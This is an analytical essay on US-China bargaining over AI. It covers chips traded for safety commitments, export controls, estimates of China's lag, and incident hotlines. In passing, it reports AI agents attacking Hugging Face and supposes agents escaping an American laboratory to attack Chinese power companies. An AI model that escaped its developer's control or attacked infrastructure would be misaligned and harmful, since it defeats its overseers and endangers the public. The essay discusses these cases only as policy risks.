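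Trump has a record as a China hawk. The Reagan Foundation's *Winning the Competition, Not the Negotiation* recalls that in 2015 he accused China of "the greatest theft in the history of the world". But a president has the hawk's advantage only if voters still consider him one, and Trump has since praised Xi, announced a G2 and held back export controls. Even in 2018, when Mattes and Weeks thought a hawkish reputation might help Trump make peace with North Korea, three other political scientists, Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Ken Schultz, were sceptical. The experiment also concerned troops in the Arctic, and respondents might judge the sale of advanced technology to a rival more harshly, whoever approved it.

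The saying about Nixon also leaves out the other leader. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that a hawk's credibility matters most where voters can punish the leader. An autocrat needs to persuade the public much less, so his own willingness to cooperate counts for more. Goldfien studied the end of the Cold War and the peace between Egypt and Israel. Both paired an elected hawk with an unelected dove: Ronald Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev, and Menachem Begin with Anwar Sadat. Xi could promise restraint on AI without worrying about an election, but few people would call him a dove, so he and Trump fit this pattern only in part.

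Advocates also appeal to Trump's ambition. RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Jason Hausenloy, argues that Trump's hopes of a Nobel Peace Prize reflect a real instinct for dealmaking, and that preventing a race to superintelligence would be his greatest legacy. *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), published by the pro-Trump think tank the America First Policy Institute, also mentions the prize. It cites a poll in which 77 per cent of respondents backed a Trump deal with China to stop terrorists using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and 9 per cent opposed it. The question, as quoted, did not mention any US concession, and the result might be quite different if the deal involved giving China Nvidia chips in return.

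### How linking issues can create a deal

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most well-known cases of issue linkage at the time seemed to be attempts to extend bargaining power from one area into another. They used the economics of exchange to explain a second kind of linkage, which benefits both sides. A government that would lose from one agreement and gain more from another will reject the first alone but accept both together. If its counterpart is in the opposite position, linking the agreements makes both possible, though each would fail by itself.

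A government that has something to trade may still decide to keep it out of a negotiation. The Nixon administration persuaded Japan to limit its textile exports by linking the limits to the return of Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since the Second World War. But Nixon refused to link trade and security in the same way with Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, although their textiles posed a similar threat and he had similar leverage.

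Sebenius's *Negotiation arithmetic* (1983) examines how adding or removing issues changes a negotiation. An extra issue can create or enlarge the zone of possible agreement, which is the range of terms that both sides prefer to no deal. It can also shrink or destroy that zone, or let the stronger side take a one-sided gain. Adding issues also complicates the negotiation, sometimes in unforeseen ways. Carraro and Marchiori's *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (2004) notes that Sebenius stressed the higher transaction costs, meaning the extra time and effort the negotiation takes.

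Agreements announced together are not necessarily linked. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reported the Washington summit's trade results and its AI dialogue together, but that alone does not show that either depended on the other.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never agree to a slower pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling", presumably of China's AI industry, to encourage a deal that binds both countries. This form of linkage would make refusal worse for China, whereas chip relief would make agreement more attractive. But China can also make threats, as its rare-earth controls of October 2025 showed.

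Mark Beall, a former head of AI strategy at the Pentagon, offers evidence that Beijing would value relief from US restrictions. He met Communist Party advisers and the directors of AI laboratories in China, and reports in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that they always complained first about export controls, then about limits on remote access to computing power and about company blacklists, and only then asked to talk about managing risk. Beall still opposes a wider bargain. He wants Washington to tighten export controls and cooperate only on a few shared dangers, but he also urges Trump to use his leverage over the inputs that China needs, which is hard to combine with those aims. If Washington will tighten its controls whatever China does, Beijing cannot earn relief by promising restraint, so the controls give Trump little leverage over AI safety.

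### A worked example

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a Chinese safety commitment would leave China worse off by 3 units and the United States better off by 5, and that relief from American chip controls would leave the United States worse off by 4 and China better off by 6.

| What happens | Result for the US | Result for China |
|---|---|---|
| China makes the commitment, and gets no chip relief | +5 | −3 |
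| The US gives chip relief, and gets no commitment | −4 | +6 |
| Both, as a package | 5 − 4 = +1 | 6 − 3 = +3 |

Neither government would make its concession alone, but both gain from the package. Adding a third issue could prevent a deal. If Beijing also demanded a concession over Taiwan worth −5 to the United States, the American result would fall from +1 to −4 and Washington would refuse. Sebenius's warning is therefore serious for a bargain as broad as Wu's.

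The table assumes that China keeps its commitment. Let *p* be the probability that it does. The United States gives up 4 either way but receives the benefit of 5 only if China complies, so its expected gain is 5*p* − 4, which is positive only if *p* exceeds 0.8. At 0.9 the United States can expect to gain 0.5, but at 0.7 it can expect to lose 0.5, even though China would probably keep its commitment.

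If the US delivers the chips first, China is less likely to comply. Once China has them, it has gained 6 whatever it does next. Keeping its commitment would reduce that gain to 3, so China would be better off by 3 if it broke the commitment, unless it expected to lose more later. If China acts first instead, the US has a similar temptation, because it would already have its 5 and could avoid a loss of 4 by withholding the chips.

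There are two ways to reduce the risk. The first is for Washington to give less relief. If it gave only 60 per cent, its loss would fall to 2.4 and China's benefit to 3.6. China would still come out ahead by 0.6, while the United States would need *p* to exceed only 0.48. The second is to deliver in instalments. If the two sides split the original package into four equal rounds, China would save 0.75 by cheating in the first but forfeit three later rounds worth 0.75 each, a total of 2.25. In the fourth round it would have nothing left to forfeit, and if both sides foresee that, the earlier rounds become less secure too. An arrangement that both governments expect to renew is therefore safer than one with a known final delivery, but even that arrangement would fail if Washington could not tell that China was cheating.

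The example also treats the two concessions as independent, which they may not be. If Chinese companies used the extra chips to train the kind of model the commitment was meant to restrain, the United States would lose more than 4 from the relief, and the commitment would be worth less than 5.

### What an ambitious agreement would contain

Calls for an ambitious agreement grew in the autumn of 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. Goldstein and Salib report that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of frontier models. In July, over 1,300 employees of such companies had asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines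 on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to check compliance.

The most detailed of these proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricted the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research while preserving access to today's useful applications. The draft sets the training limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and relies on tracking AI chips to verify that the limits are followed.

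Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants coordination with China but would keep chips out of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), coordination with authoritarian governments was the last and most distant step of his plan. He proposed it only "to the extent this is possible" and stressed how hard it would be to verify. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he repeated that Washington should pursue coordination on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he praised the White House for agreeing to the incident channel.

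In his September essay, Amodei had asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Chinese government dismissed the plan. Advocates of linkage could have predicted this reaction, because Amodei was asking China to slow down while urging Washington to withhold what China most wanted. But Beijing was responding to an American executive, and it might treat an offer from Trump differently.

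| Proposal | What both governments would limit | The place of trade and chips |
|---|---|---|
| Wu | Nothing in AI; talks only | US eases export controls; China eases limits on rare earths and buys more |
| Dugan | Robotics and self-improving AI, under a safety pledge | Terms on Taiwan's exports in the same package |
| Hausenloy | Any development of superintelligence | No trade concessions; the US could threaten cyberattacks on data centres that broke the rules |
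| Goldstein and Salib | The pace of AI development | US threatens throttling to bring China to a deal |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | The scale of training, and dangerous research | Chip tracking, as a means of checking |
| Amodei | The pace of AI development, if compliance can be checked | US keeps its export controls |

Limits on the scale of training fit a bargain over chips particularly well. If inspectors could confirm that Chinese buyers were not using American chips for forbidden training runs, selling those chips would be less dangerous. In the worked example, the loss to the United States might fall from 4 to 2, so it would need *p* to exceed only 0.4. A pledge not to build self-improving AI fits less well, because researchers could break it using chips they already had.

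These proposals go far beyond anything the two governments have discussed in public. Salvador more modestly hoped that by September the two governments would reach agreements ready to implement on the spread of dangerous models and on standards for acceptable use. The Washington summit fell short of that. Just before the summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely and saw more room for narrower cooperation on the worst risks.

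### The danger of an empty deal

Trump's appetite for achievements could also ruin a bargain, because a leader who values any deal may accept an empty one. In July 2026 an article in Fair Observer described his approach to Beijing as a search for a "short-term, quantifiable" grand bargain that he could turn into votes and economic data, and cited his boasts about a sale of 200 Boeing aircraft. Aircraft sales are easy to count, but when a promise to keep AI under human control is announced, observers cannot tell whether anyone intends to carry it out.

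To see how large the distortion could be in the worked example, suppose that announcing a deal is worth 2 to Trump personally, whatever China does afterwards. He would then accept whenever 5*p* + 2 exceeds 4, or *p* exceeds 0.4, although the deal would benefit the country only if *p* exceeded 0.8. If the chance of Chinese compliance were 50%, Trump would gain 0.5 and the United States would lose 1.5.

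Defenders of the wider bargain have a reasonable answer to part of this. An empty declaration does little damage unless Washington gives up something for it, such as chips. Trump's wish for visible results is also compatible with detailed terms. An AI agreement could be as exact as the Busan deal was on soybeans, with a limit on training and a date for the first inspection, and Trump could announce those terms just as proudly.

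Public opinion gives Trump some reason to care whether a deal works. In Mattes and Weeks's experiment, voters punished even a hawk whose conciliatory gesture failed. Han similarly found, in a survey experiment with 2,324 participants, that support for de-escalation in the South China Sea fell if China's cooperation was inconsistent or declined over time. But a laboratory could break an AI commitment for years before any voter heard of it, whereas troops and ships are visible. Trump also cannot be elected again, so voters might punish his successor instead.

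To guard against an empty deal, Washington would therefore have to rely mainly on the terms, releasing chips only as China carried out specific obligations. Neither government has yet published a Chinese commitment on AI precise enough to justify releasing chips in return.

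## The case that dealmaking turns AI into a trade in chips

Critics of a wider bargain often combine three objections. They predict that Trump will trade chips for soybeans, rare earths or revenue, and that safety will drop out of the talks. They argue that even trading chips for safety would be a bad exchange, because the chips would keep working after Beijing abandoned its promise. And they warn that a smaller American lead in AI would give Beijing less reason to negotiate. Any one of these objections could be right even if the others were wrong. A tougher president might keep safety on the agenda and still make a bad exchange, and China could keep every promise in a deal that ended the American lead.

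### Chips for trade

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in January 2026 that the administration was using export controls as a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Rhodium Group, a research firm, noted that officials had themselves described the 2025 return of Nvidia's H20 to the Chinese market in those terms.

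Safety could drop out of the talks without anyone deciding to drop it. Bessent and He Lifeng, who handle both trade and AI, are working to the trade truce's expiry dates, and negotiators short of time tend to settle whatever they can already define. They can specify a soybean purchase by tonnage and a chip licence by quantity and buyer, but a promise about dangerous models needs months of technical work before anyone can write it down.

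The May summit offers an example, although it does not prove that talk of chips displaced talk of AI risk. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* lists Washington's terms for selling the H200 to China, which capped sales at half of Nvidia's American sales, required a US-headquartered laboratory to verify each shipment, and included a 25 per cent revenue share. When reporters asked Trump what AI guardrails he had discussed with Xi, he said "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". Before the summit, Semafor reported that investors were focused on possible talks about export controls, while analysts doubted that Beijing would accept significant guardrails.

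Taking a share of chip sales also gives the government a financial incentive to approve them. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, objected in August 2025 to reports that the government would take a cut of H20 sales. Axios (2025) reported that he feared the precedent would encourage the government to grant licences.

A president can also weaken controls just to protect the relationship with China. In November 2026 Trump defended the Commerce Department's delay in designating Megaspeed as a security threat. The Singapore data-centre company was under investigation over the diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Trump said acting sooner could have caused "a blow-up with China", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). China is not known to have given anything in return for the delay.

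The same episode shows that the officials who negotiate over trade do not always want to sell chips, which complicates the critics' account. Bessent and Greer, the trade negotiators, wanted tighter rules on Chinese use of data centres abroad, while the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, resisted. Washington issued the rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The day after the meeting, Bessent said that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were needed, according to Associated Press' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Beijing therefore has a reason to cultivate the officials who do want to sell. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, expects Xi's team to work on the friendlier parts of Trump's administration before Miami, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as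 Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

Congress could make such trades harder. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his legal powers to publish information on Nvidia's and AMD's licence applications for China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips. Such a review would also slow an exchange of chips for safety.

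The prediction that Trump's government will drop safety from the deal as it bargains is plausible, but it isn't an objection to an agreement that would release chips only after China had completed defined safety steps.

### Why chips for safety could still be a bad exchange

Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, would reject even that text. In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), he compared selling the H200 to selling the propulsion systems that make American nuclear submarines quiet. He expects the chips to help China with nuclear weapons, cyber warfare and autonomous drones, among other things. If he is right, hardly any promise would justify the sale. But the comparison is strained, because Nvidia sells its chips to ordinary businesses around the world and nobody does that with submarine propulsion.

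Chris McGuire's objection is based more on Beijing's motives than on the military uses of any one chip. McGuire led US–China AI policy on Joe Biden's National Security Council and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing sees dialogues on AI safety as a chance to get technology. He expects Beijing to treat any limit on its AI as a form of arms control, which it has long resisted. Prominent Chinese military strategists call arms control a "struggle" in which great powers defend the advantages they already have, and they partly blame the Soviet Union's decline on its concessions to Washington.

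Beijing could also undo its half of such an exchange more easily than Washington could undo its own. Beijing could abandon its promise overnight, possibly without telling anyone. Washington could respond by restoring a tariff within days, but it could not recall a chip from a data centre in Shenzhen. A Chinese company would keep any model it had trained on the chip even after the chip wore out. Moolenaar is similarly suspicious of the trade truce, which he called "only a temporary one-year commitment" in remarks reported by Kharon, adding that China often fails to live up to its commitments. Before the Beijing summit, he said in TSPR's interview *A look at Trump's goals for his summit in China* (2026) that trust had to come from measuring how China had performed on previous agreements.

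Delivering in instalments limits the loss, as in the previous section's example, but Washington still cannot take back chips once they are delivered. Two other features of the technology help Washington more. The first is that chips lose value quickly. McGuire says that the computing power needed to develop and serve a leading model is growing exponentially. If it doubled every year, for illustration, a stock of chips that met a Chinese laboratory's whole need on delivery would meet a quarter of it two years later. The laboratory would have to keep buying, and Washington would recover some leverage. But the laboratory could train several dangerous models in those two years.

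Computing power can also be rented. If Chinese companies rented chips in data centres abroad, Washington could order the data centres to cut them off. China would keep the models it had already trained but could no longer use those chips to train more. McGuire and many members of Congress regard renting as a loophole and want to close it. For a president determined to trade computing power for safety, though, offering rented access would be much less risky than offering hardware. The argument that chip concessions can't be reversed is therefore strong against a single large sale but considerably weaker against rented access.

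### The American lead as leverage

McGuire's main argument is that China will not accept real limits while it believes it can catch up and does not fear American reprisals. Washington could loosen its controls and hope for good faith, wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, or tighten the controls until China fell much further behind. He favours the last because he thinks China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would accept limits on its own in return. He also thinks China would be more likely to comply, because the United States could use its better models to detect and punish cheating.

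He estimates that much tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He writes that models' hacking capability is doubling every four months. If that pace held, an eight-month lead would amount to two doublings, a fourfold advantage, and a twenty-four-month lead to six doublings, a 64-fold advantage. On those assumptions, the government that was behind would have much more to fear from the longer lead.

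The revival of talks after Mythos gives this some support, but the model had alarmed Washington as well as Beijing. In McGuire's own historical example, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, nine months after the Cuban crisis had frightened both of them. The example is better evidence that a shared scare brings rivals to agreement than that a widening lead does.

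China's response to falling two years behind is also uncertain. Goldstein and Salib, who also favour pressure, do not expect Beijing to accept permanent second place. It might restrict rare earths again, or steal more technology, before it signed anything. And an American government with a two-year lead might decide it no longer needed limits on its own companies, which McGuire would have it offer China in return.

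### How large the lead is

Estimates of how far China trails the US in AI range from almost nothing to about nine months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) describe a very small gap. A Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* found a four-month lag for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The research group Epoch AI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found longer lags. *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026) also found a longer lag, after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. The most recent estimate is in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), which attributes China's difficulties partly to export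 controls.

| Source | What it covers | How far China is behind |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Top US and Chinese models | Gap closed "almost completely" |
| China Daily | Top models, October 2026 | Around 3 per cent in performance |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese open-weight models | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Froman and McGuire | China's position after Kimi K3, July 2026 | 6 to 8 months |
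| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Ahmed | Outlook in late November 2026 | Possibly up to 9 months |

Much of the disagreement is about which tests to use. The Chinese company DeepSeek's own figures put its V4 model about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which included tests that are not public, judged it comparable to GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. V4 scored 97 per cent on one mathematics test, against 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44 against 78 on a private software test. Estimates of a 3 per cent gap and an eight-month gap can therefore both be accurate. *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks understate the distance between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

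CAISI's method treats models as students sitting an exam. Each model *i* has a capability θ*ᵢ* and each question *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the probability of a correct answer is

*pᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*))

CAISI then converts capability into points, and each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, a difference of 460 points, which multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. On a task V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

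The most credible estimate for 2026 is that Chinese models trail American ones by six to nine months, though the gap could be smaller. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. That is not a comparison of countries, but Chinese companies make some of the best open-weight models. CAISI (2026) judged that one of them, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. The gap could also be larger, because CAISI's trend compares publicly released models and leaves out any that American companies hold back.

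### What more chips would do to the gap

A laboratory with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers. China makes few advanced chips. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cites an IFP estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. IFP estimates American production at the equivalent of about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, so Huawei's output would be equivalent to roughly 70,000 to 140,000.

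Even moderate imports could therefore matter. In May Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or about 750,000 in all. If an H200 had only a fifth of a B300's performance, that total would equal 150,000 B300s, more than Huawei's expected output for the year. Few had shipped by July, according to an official quoted by FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that opposes the sales. AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'* (2026) quotes McGuire as saying that every chip Nvidia sells to China is one fewer for American companies. This is true as long as Nvidia cannot make enough for everyone.

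Chinese laboratories have other ways to keep up, including distillation, in which a company queries a rival's model hundreds of thousands or millions of times and trains its own model on the answers. The White House says Moonshot used banned American chips in Thailand to train Kimi K3, partly on data illicitly obtained from American laboratories. McGuire argues that distillation replaces only part of the training process and that the rest requires computing power, so computing power is the best place to apply pressure.

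McGuire's reasoning is sound, but his figure of eighteen to twenty-four months is a judgement with no published calculation to support it. Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones on average through several years of export controls. McGuire can answer that the controls had large gaps. Until Washington closes them, nobody can say how much of the lag depends on chips.

### Keeping Chinese firms dependent

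Nvidia and Trump administration officials reply that sales help American security, because Chinese companies that use American technology will rely on it instead of Huawei's. Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025) reported this argument during the dispute over the H20. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, also defended sales of the H200, saying that the chip was a generation behind the Blackwell chips that remained under export controls and that selling it kept revenue and jobs in the United States.

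Pottinger calls the idea of Chinese "addiction" a myth. He quotes Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who said in January 2026 that the purpose of importing technology was "to catch up better". In December 2025, Beijing set aside nearly $70 billion for its chip industry, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* noted in autumn 2025 that Chinese regulators had told companies not to buy Nvidia chips. So Beijing can decide how much dependence to tolerate, and it will probably use imports to cover shortages while its own industry grows.

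China does depend on American technology in the short run. Kimi K3 is too large to run on a laptop and needs sophisticated chips, almost all of them American, and McGuire himself says that China is becoming more reliant on American technology. But dependence gives Washington leverage only if it is willing to stop the supply, and sales make that harder because Nvidia would lose customers and the government would lose its share of the revenue. The dependence argument therefore doesn't justify selling chips unconditionally, though it is more persuasive for sales that Washington has credibly tied to China's conduct.

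### Whether the controls are losing value

Some analysts think Washington should bargain with its export controls soon, before Chinese chips make them worthless. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) described Beijing as less eager for relief in May because it was becoming more self-sufficient. Ruwitch (2025), in *In the shadow of U.S. export controls*, described a Chinese chip industry rushing to free its technology from Western control. White House officials reportedly concluded in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system that links many weaker chips together, performed as well as a similar Nvidia system. Moolenaar questioned that assessment in a letter to the commerce secretary, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025).

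The production figures support Moolenaar. Feith estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei can make up for weaker chips with quantity only if it can produce enough of them. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, according to Pottinger, Alibaba's Lin Junyang gave at most a 20 per cent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, and Tencent's Yao Shunyu called production capacity the main bottleneck.

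Beijing's apparent lack of urgency may also have been a negotiating posture. By November, Garcia Herrero thought it very important for China to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". The controls will probably lose value eventually, but on current figures they are becoming more valuable, so Washington has little reason to hurry to trade them away. The case for trading them soon would be much stronger if Huawei's output grew faster than its published plans imply.

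### What a lead cannot prevent

The best reply to the critics is that being ahead of China does not make AI safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on American models, and a longer lead would not have stopped them.

A model can be dangerous even if it lags behind the frontier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the leading models on hacking tests. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that its safeguards did not block requests for help with attacks. Because Moonshot published the model's weights, users could remove such safeguards anyway.

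A longer lead does give defenders more time. Mythos appeared in April 2026. At a lag of eight months, a Chinese model of similar ability would arrive around December 2026, and at twenty-four months around April 2028. Hospitals, banks and power companies could use those extra sixteen months to repair their software, but Washington would still need Beijing's help to keep the Chinese model from criminals once it arrived. In CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026), the host suggested that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might serve as a template for AI safety negotiations in two or three years.

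This refutes the view that America's lead can substitute for an agreement, which Pottinger's testimony comes close to endorsing, but it doesn't refute McGuire's position. McGuire accepts that the risk from terrorists and criminals will require cooperation in the long run, and he wants the lead in order to secure that cooperation. A longer lead could also let American laboratories spend more time testing their models without being overtaken by China. But the laboratories would still be competing with one another, and export controls do not slow that competition.

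## The case for narrow AI risk talks kept apart from trade

Advocates of a wider bargain would offer China chips in exchange for promises on AI safety, while McGuire would withhold chips until Beijing felt threatened enough to make those promises. A third group would leave chips out of the talks and have the two governments discuss a few dangers that threaten both countries, with neither side asking for or making concessions.

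Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argued for narrow AI risk talks kept apart from trade in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), published the day before the Beijing summit. He wanted Washington to refuse to trade chips for safety, and thought a grand bargain to ease the AI competition was neither realistic nor desirable. He believed narrow talks could do better than the failed Geneva round of 2024 because China had begun to take the most extreme risks seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, had developed its own tests for these risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the results similar to his company's.

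In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Singer's colleague Matt Sheehan argues that AI safety is a complex, changing problem, and that progress on it takes a genuine desire to solve it. He thinks a half-hearted effort that China made as a concession to Washington would fail, and he would walk away if Chinese officials only wanted looser export controls. This is convincing for research into making models safe, which nobody does well unwillingly. It is less convincing for a limit on the size of training runs, because a laboratory could comply with one grudgingly.

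NCAFP (2026) gave different reasons to doubt that a large bargain was possible. Major concessions would probably be too damaging, politically and strategically, for both governments, and Beijing expected Washington to return to competition eventually.

Several Chinese scholars also favour narrow talks. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by members of its unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing. In one, Qi Haotian writes that preventing harm by malicious groups is "not a concession to geopolitical rivals". Zheng Lefeng adds that the aim is to keep the most dangerous capabilities from such groups, not to constrain the other country's AI development.

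Keeping safety talks separate from trade has some support in both countries, though each side is guarding against the other. The American proponents want to stop Beijing from using safety talks to get chips, while Cai (2026), in *Shared safety responsibility*, wants to stop Washington from using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange.

### When neither side needs paying

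The argument starts from the premise that each government has its own reason to prevent an AI accident or terrorist use of a capable model, because either could hurt its country. Kyle Chan says in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* (Hass and Chan), an interview with his Brookings colleague Ryan Hass, that reducing such risks does not require "broad trust, strategic alignment, or compromise on national interests".

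The premise is that a government needs no inducement to take a step that leaves it better off even if the other government gives nothing in return. A shared interest in avoiding disaster is not enough to meet this condition. Both governments would also be better off without a reckless race to build stronger models, but each keeps racing because it would bear the disadvantages of slowing down while much of the benefit would go to the other.

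Making concessions to secure something both sides want can also encourage one side to threaten to withdraw it. Suppose, for illustration, that a channel for AI warnings is worth 2 units to China, but the US has granted chip licences worth 6 to secure China's participation. China now knows that the US will make concessions for the channel, so it might threaten to close it unless it gets another batch of licences. If the threat works, China gains another 6. If it fails and China closes the channel, China loses 2. The threat is worth making whenever it has more than a one in four chance of working. If the US had never granted licences for the channel, China would have less reason to expect the threat to work.

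However, Beijing can use talks as leverage even if it received no concession for starting them. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, notes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Kimmel uses this to show how political crises end dialogues. It also shows the limits of separation, because Beijing suspended the climate talks even though they had nothing to do with Taiwan. Keeping AI talks separate from trade removes one reason to suspend them, and they would be safer still if Beijing had something to lose by ending them.

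### Warnings, tests and limits

A warning about a cyberattack fits the premise best. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese power companies, a prompt call from Washington would lower the risk of mistaken retaliation against the United States and give Beijing time to defend itself. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, warns that governments may find it harder to tell malfunctions from attacks as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque. In the Brookings collection, Chan adds the case of a criminal group that makes its attack appear to come from the other country.

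A government that warns the other about an AI incident has to admit an embarrassing failure and may reveal something about its own systems, but avoiding retaliation matters far more. Neither government therefore needs trade concessions on chips or soybeans in return. The two countries already have a leaders' hotline and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a dedicated line because the existing ones fall short on speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. Washington could make a warning more believable by including details that Chinese engineers could check, such as which servers the AI agents were using.

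Even here, a shared interest does not guarantee that a call will be answered. Kimmel recalls that during the spy balloon incident of 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart over the Defense Telephone Link, but the Chinese military did not connect him. The balloon was China's, so Beijing may have seen little to gain from talking. The premise of a shared interest covers accidents and attacks by third parties, but a government that had ordered an attack would either stay silent or use the line to lie.

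Exchanging methods for testing models is also fairly well suited to talks kept apart from trade. If an American test helps a Chinese laboratory discover that its model can design a pathogen, Americans are safer even if China sends nothing back. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, cite an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. They suggest that the two governments compare methods of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

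The risk is that the other side can learn how to build a dangerous ability from a test for it. As a rule of thumb, Sheehan suggests that Washington should probably want even its adversaries to use a technique that would make a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. Nobody can measure either quantity that precisely, but the figures illustrate how far he thinks the gain in safety should exceed the gain in capability. Where technical detail is too risky to share, he would have officials discuss broader approaches to testing.

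Sheehan also thinks the United States has something to learn from China, which over four years has built a system of compulsory registration and testing for AI models without dramatically slowing innovation. He would not copy the system, since much of it serves censorship and state control, but he thinks American regulators could study how it works.

The weakness of such an exchange is that laboratories need not use what they learn. A Chinese company has good reason to adopt a test that shows whether a model might escape the company's control, because the company would probably be the first victim. It has less reason to adopt a test that would delay a profitable release, especially if any harm from the model would probably fall on people abroad.

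Limits on the most capable models do not fit the premise. Suppose that a government loses 4 units by holding back its best models, and that each government's restraint makes both countries safer by 3 units. If only Washington holds back, the United States loses 1 and China gains 3. If both hold back, each gains 2. But each government is better off by 1 if it does not hold back, whatever the other does, so neither will hold back without a promise from the other and a way to check it.

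Such a promise would be an exchange even if it involved no chips. And suppose restraint set China back by 7, because it would lock China into second place. China would then be 1 worse off even if both countries held back, so Beijing would refuse unless Washington added something from outside AI safety. Washington might have to offer chip relief, which would again support the case for a wider bargain.

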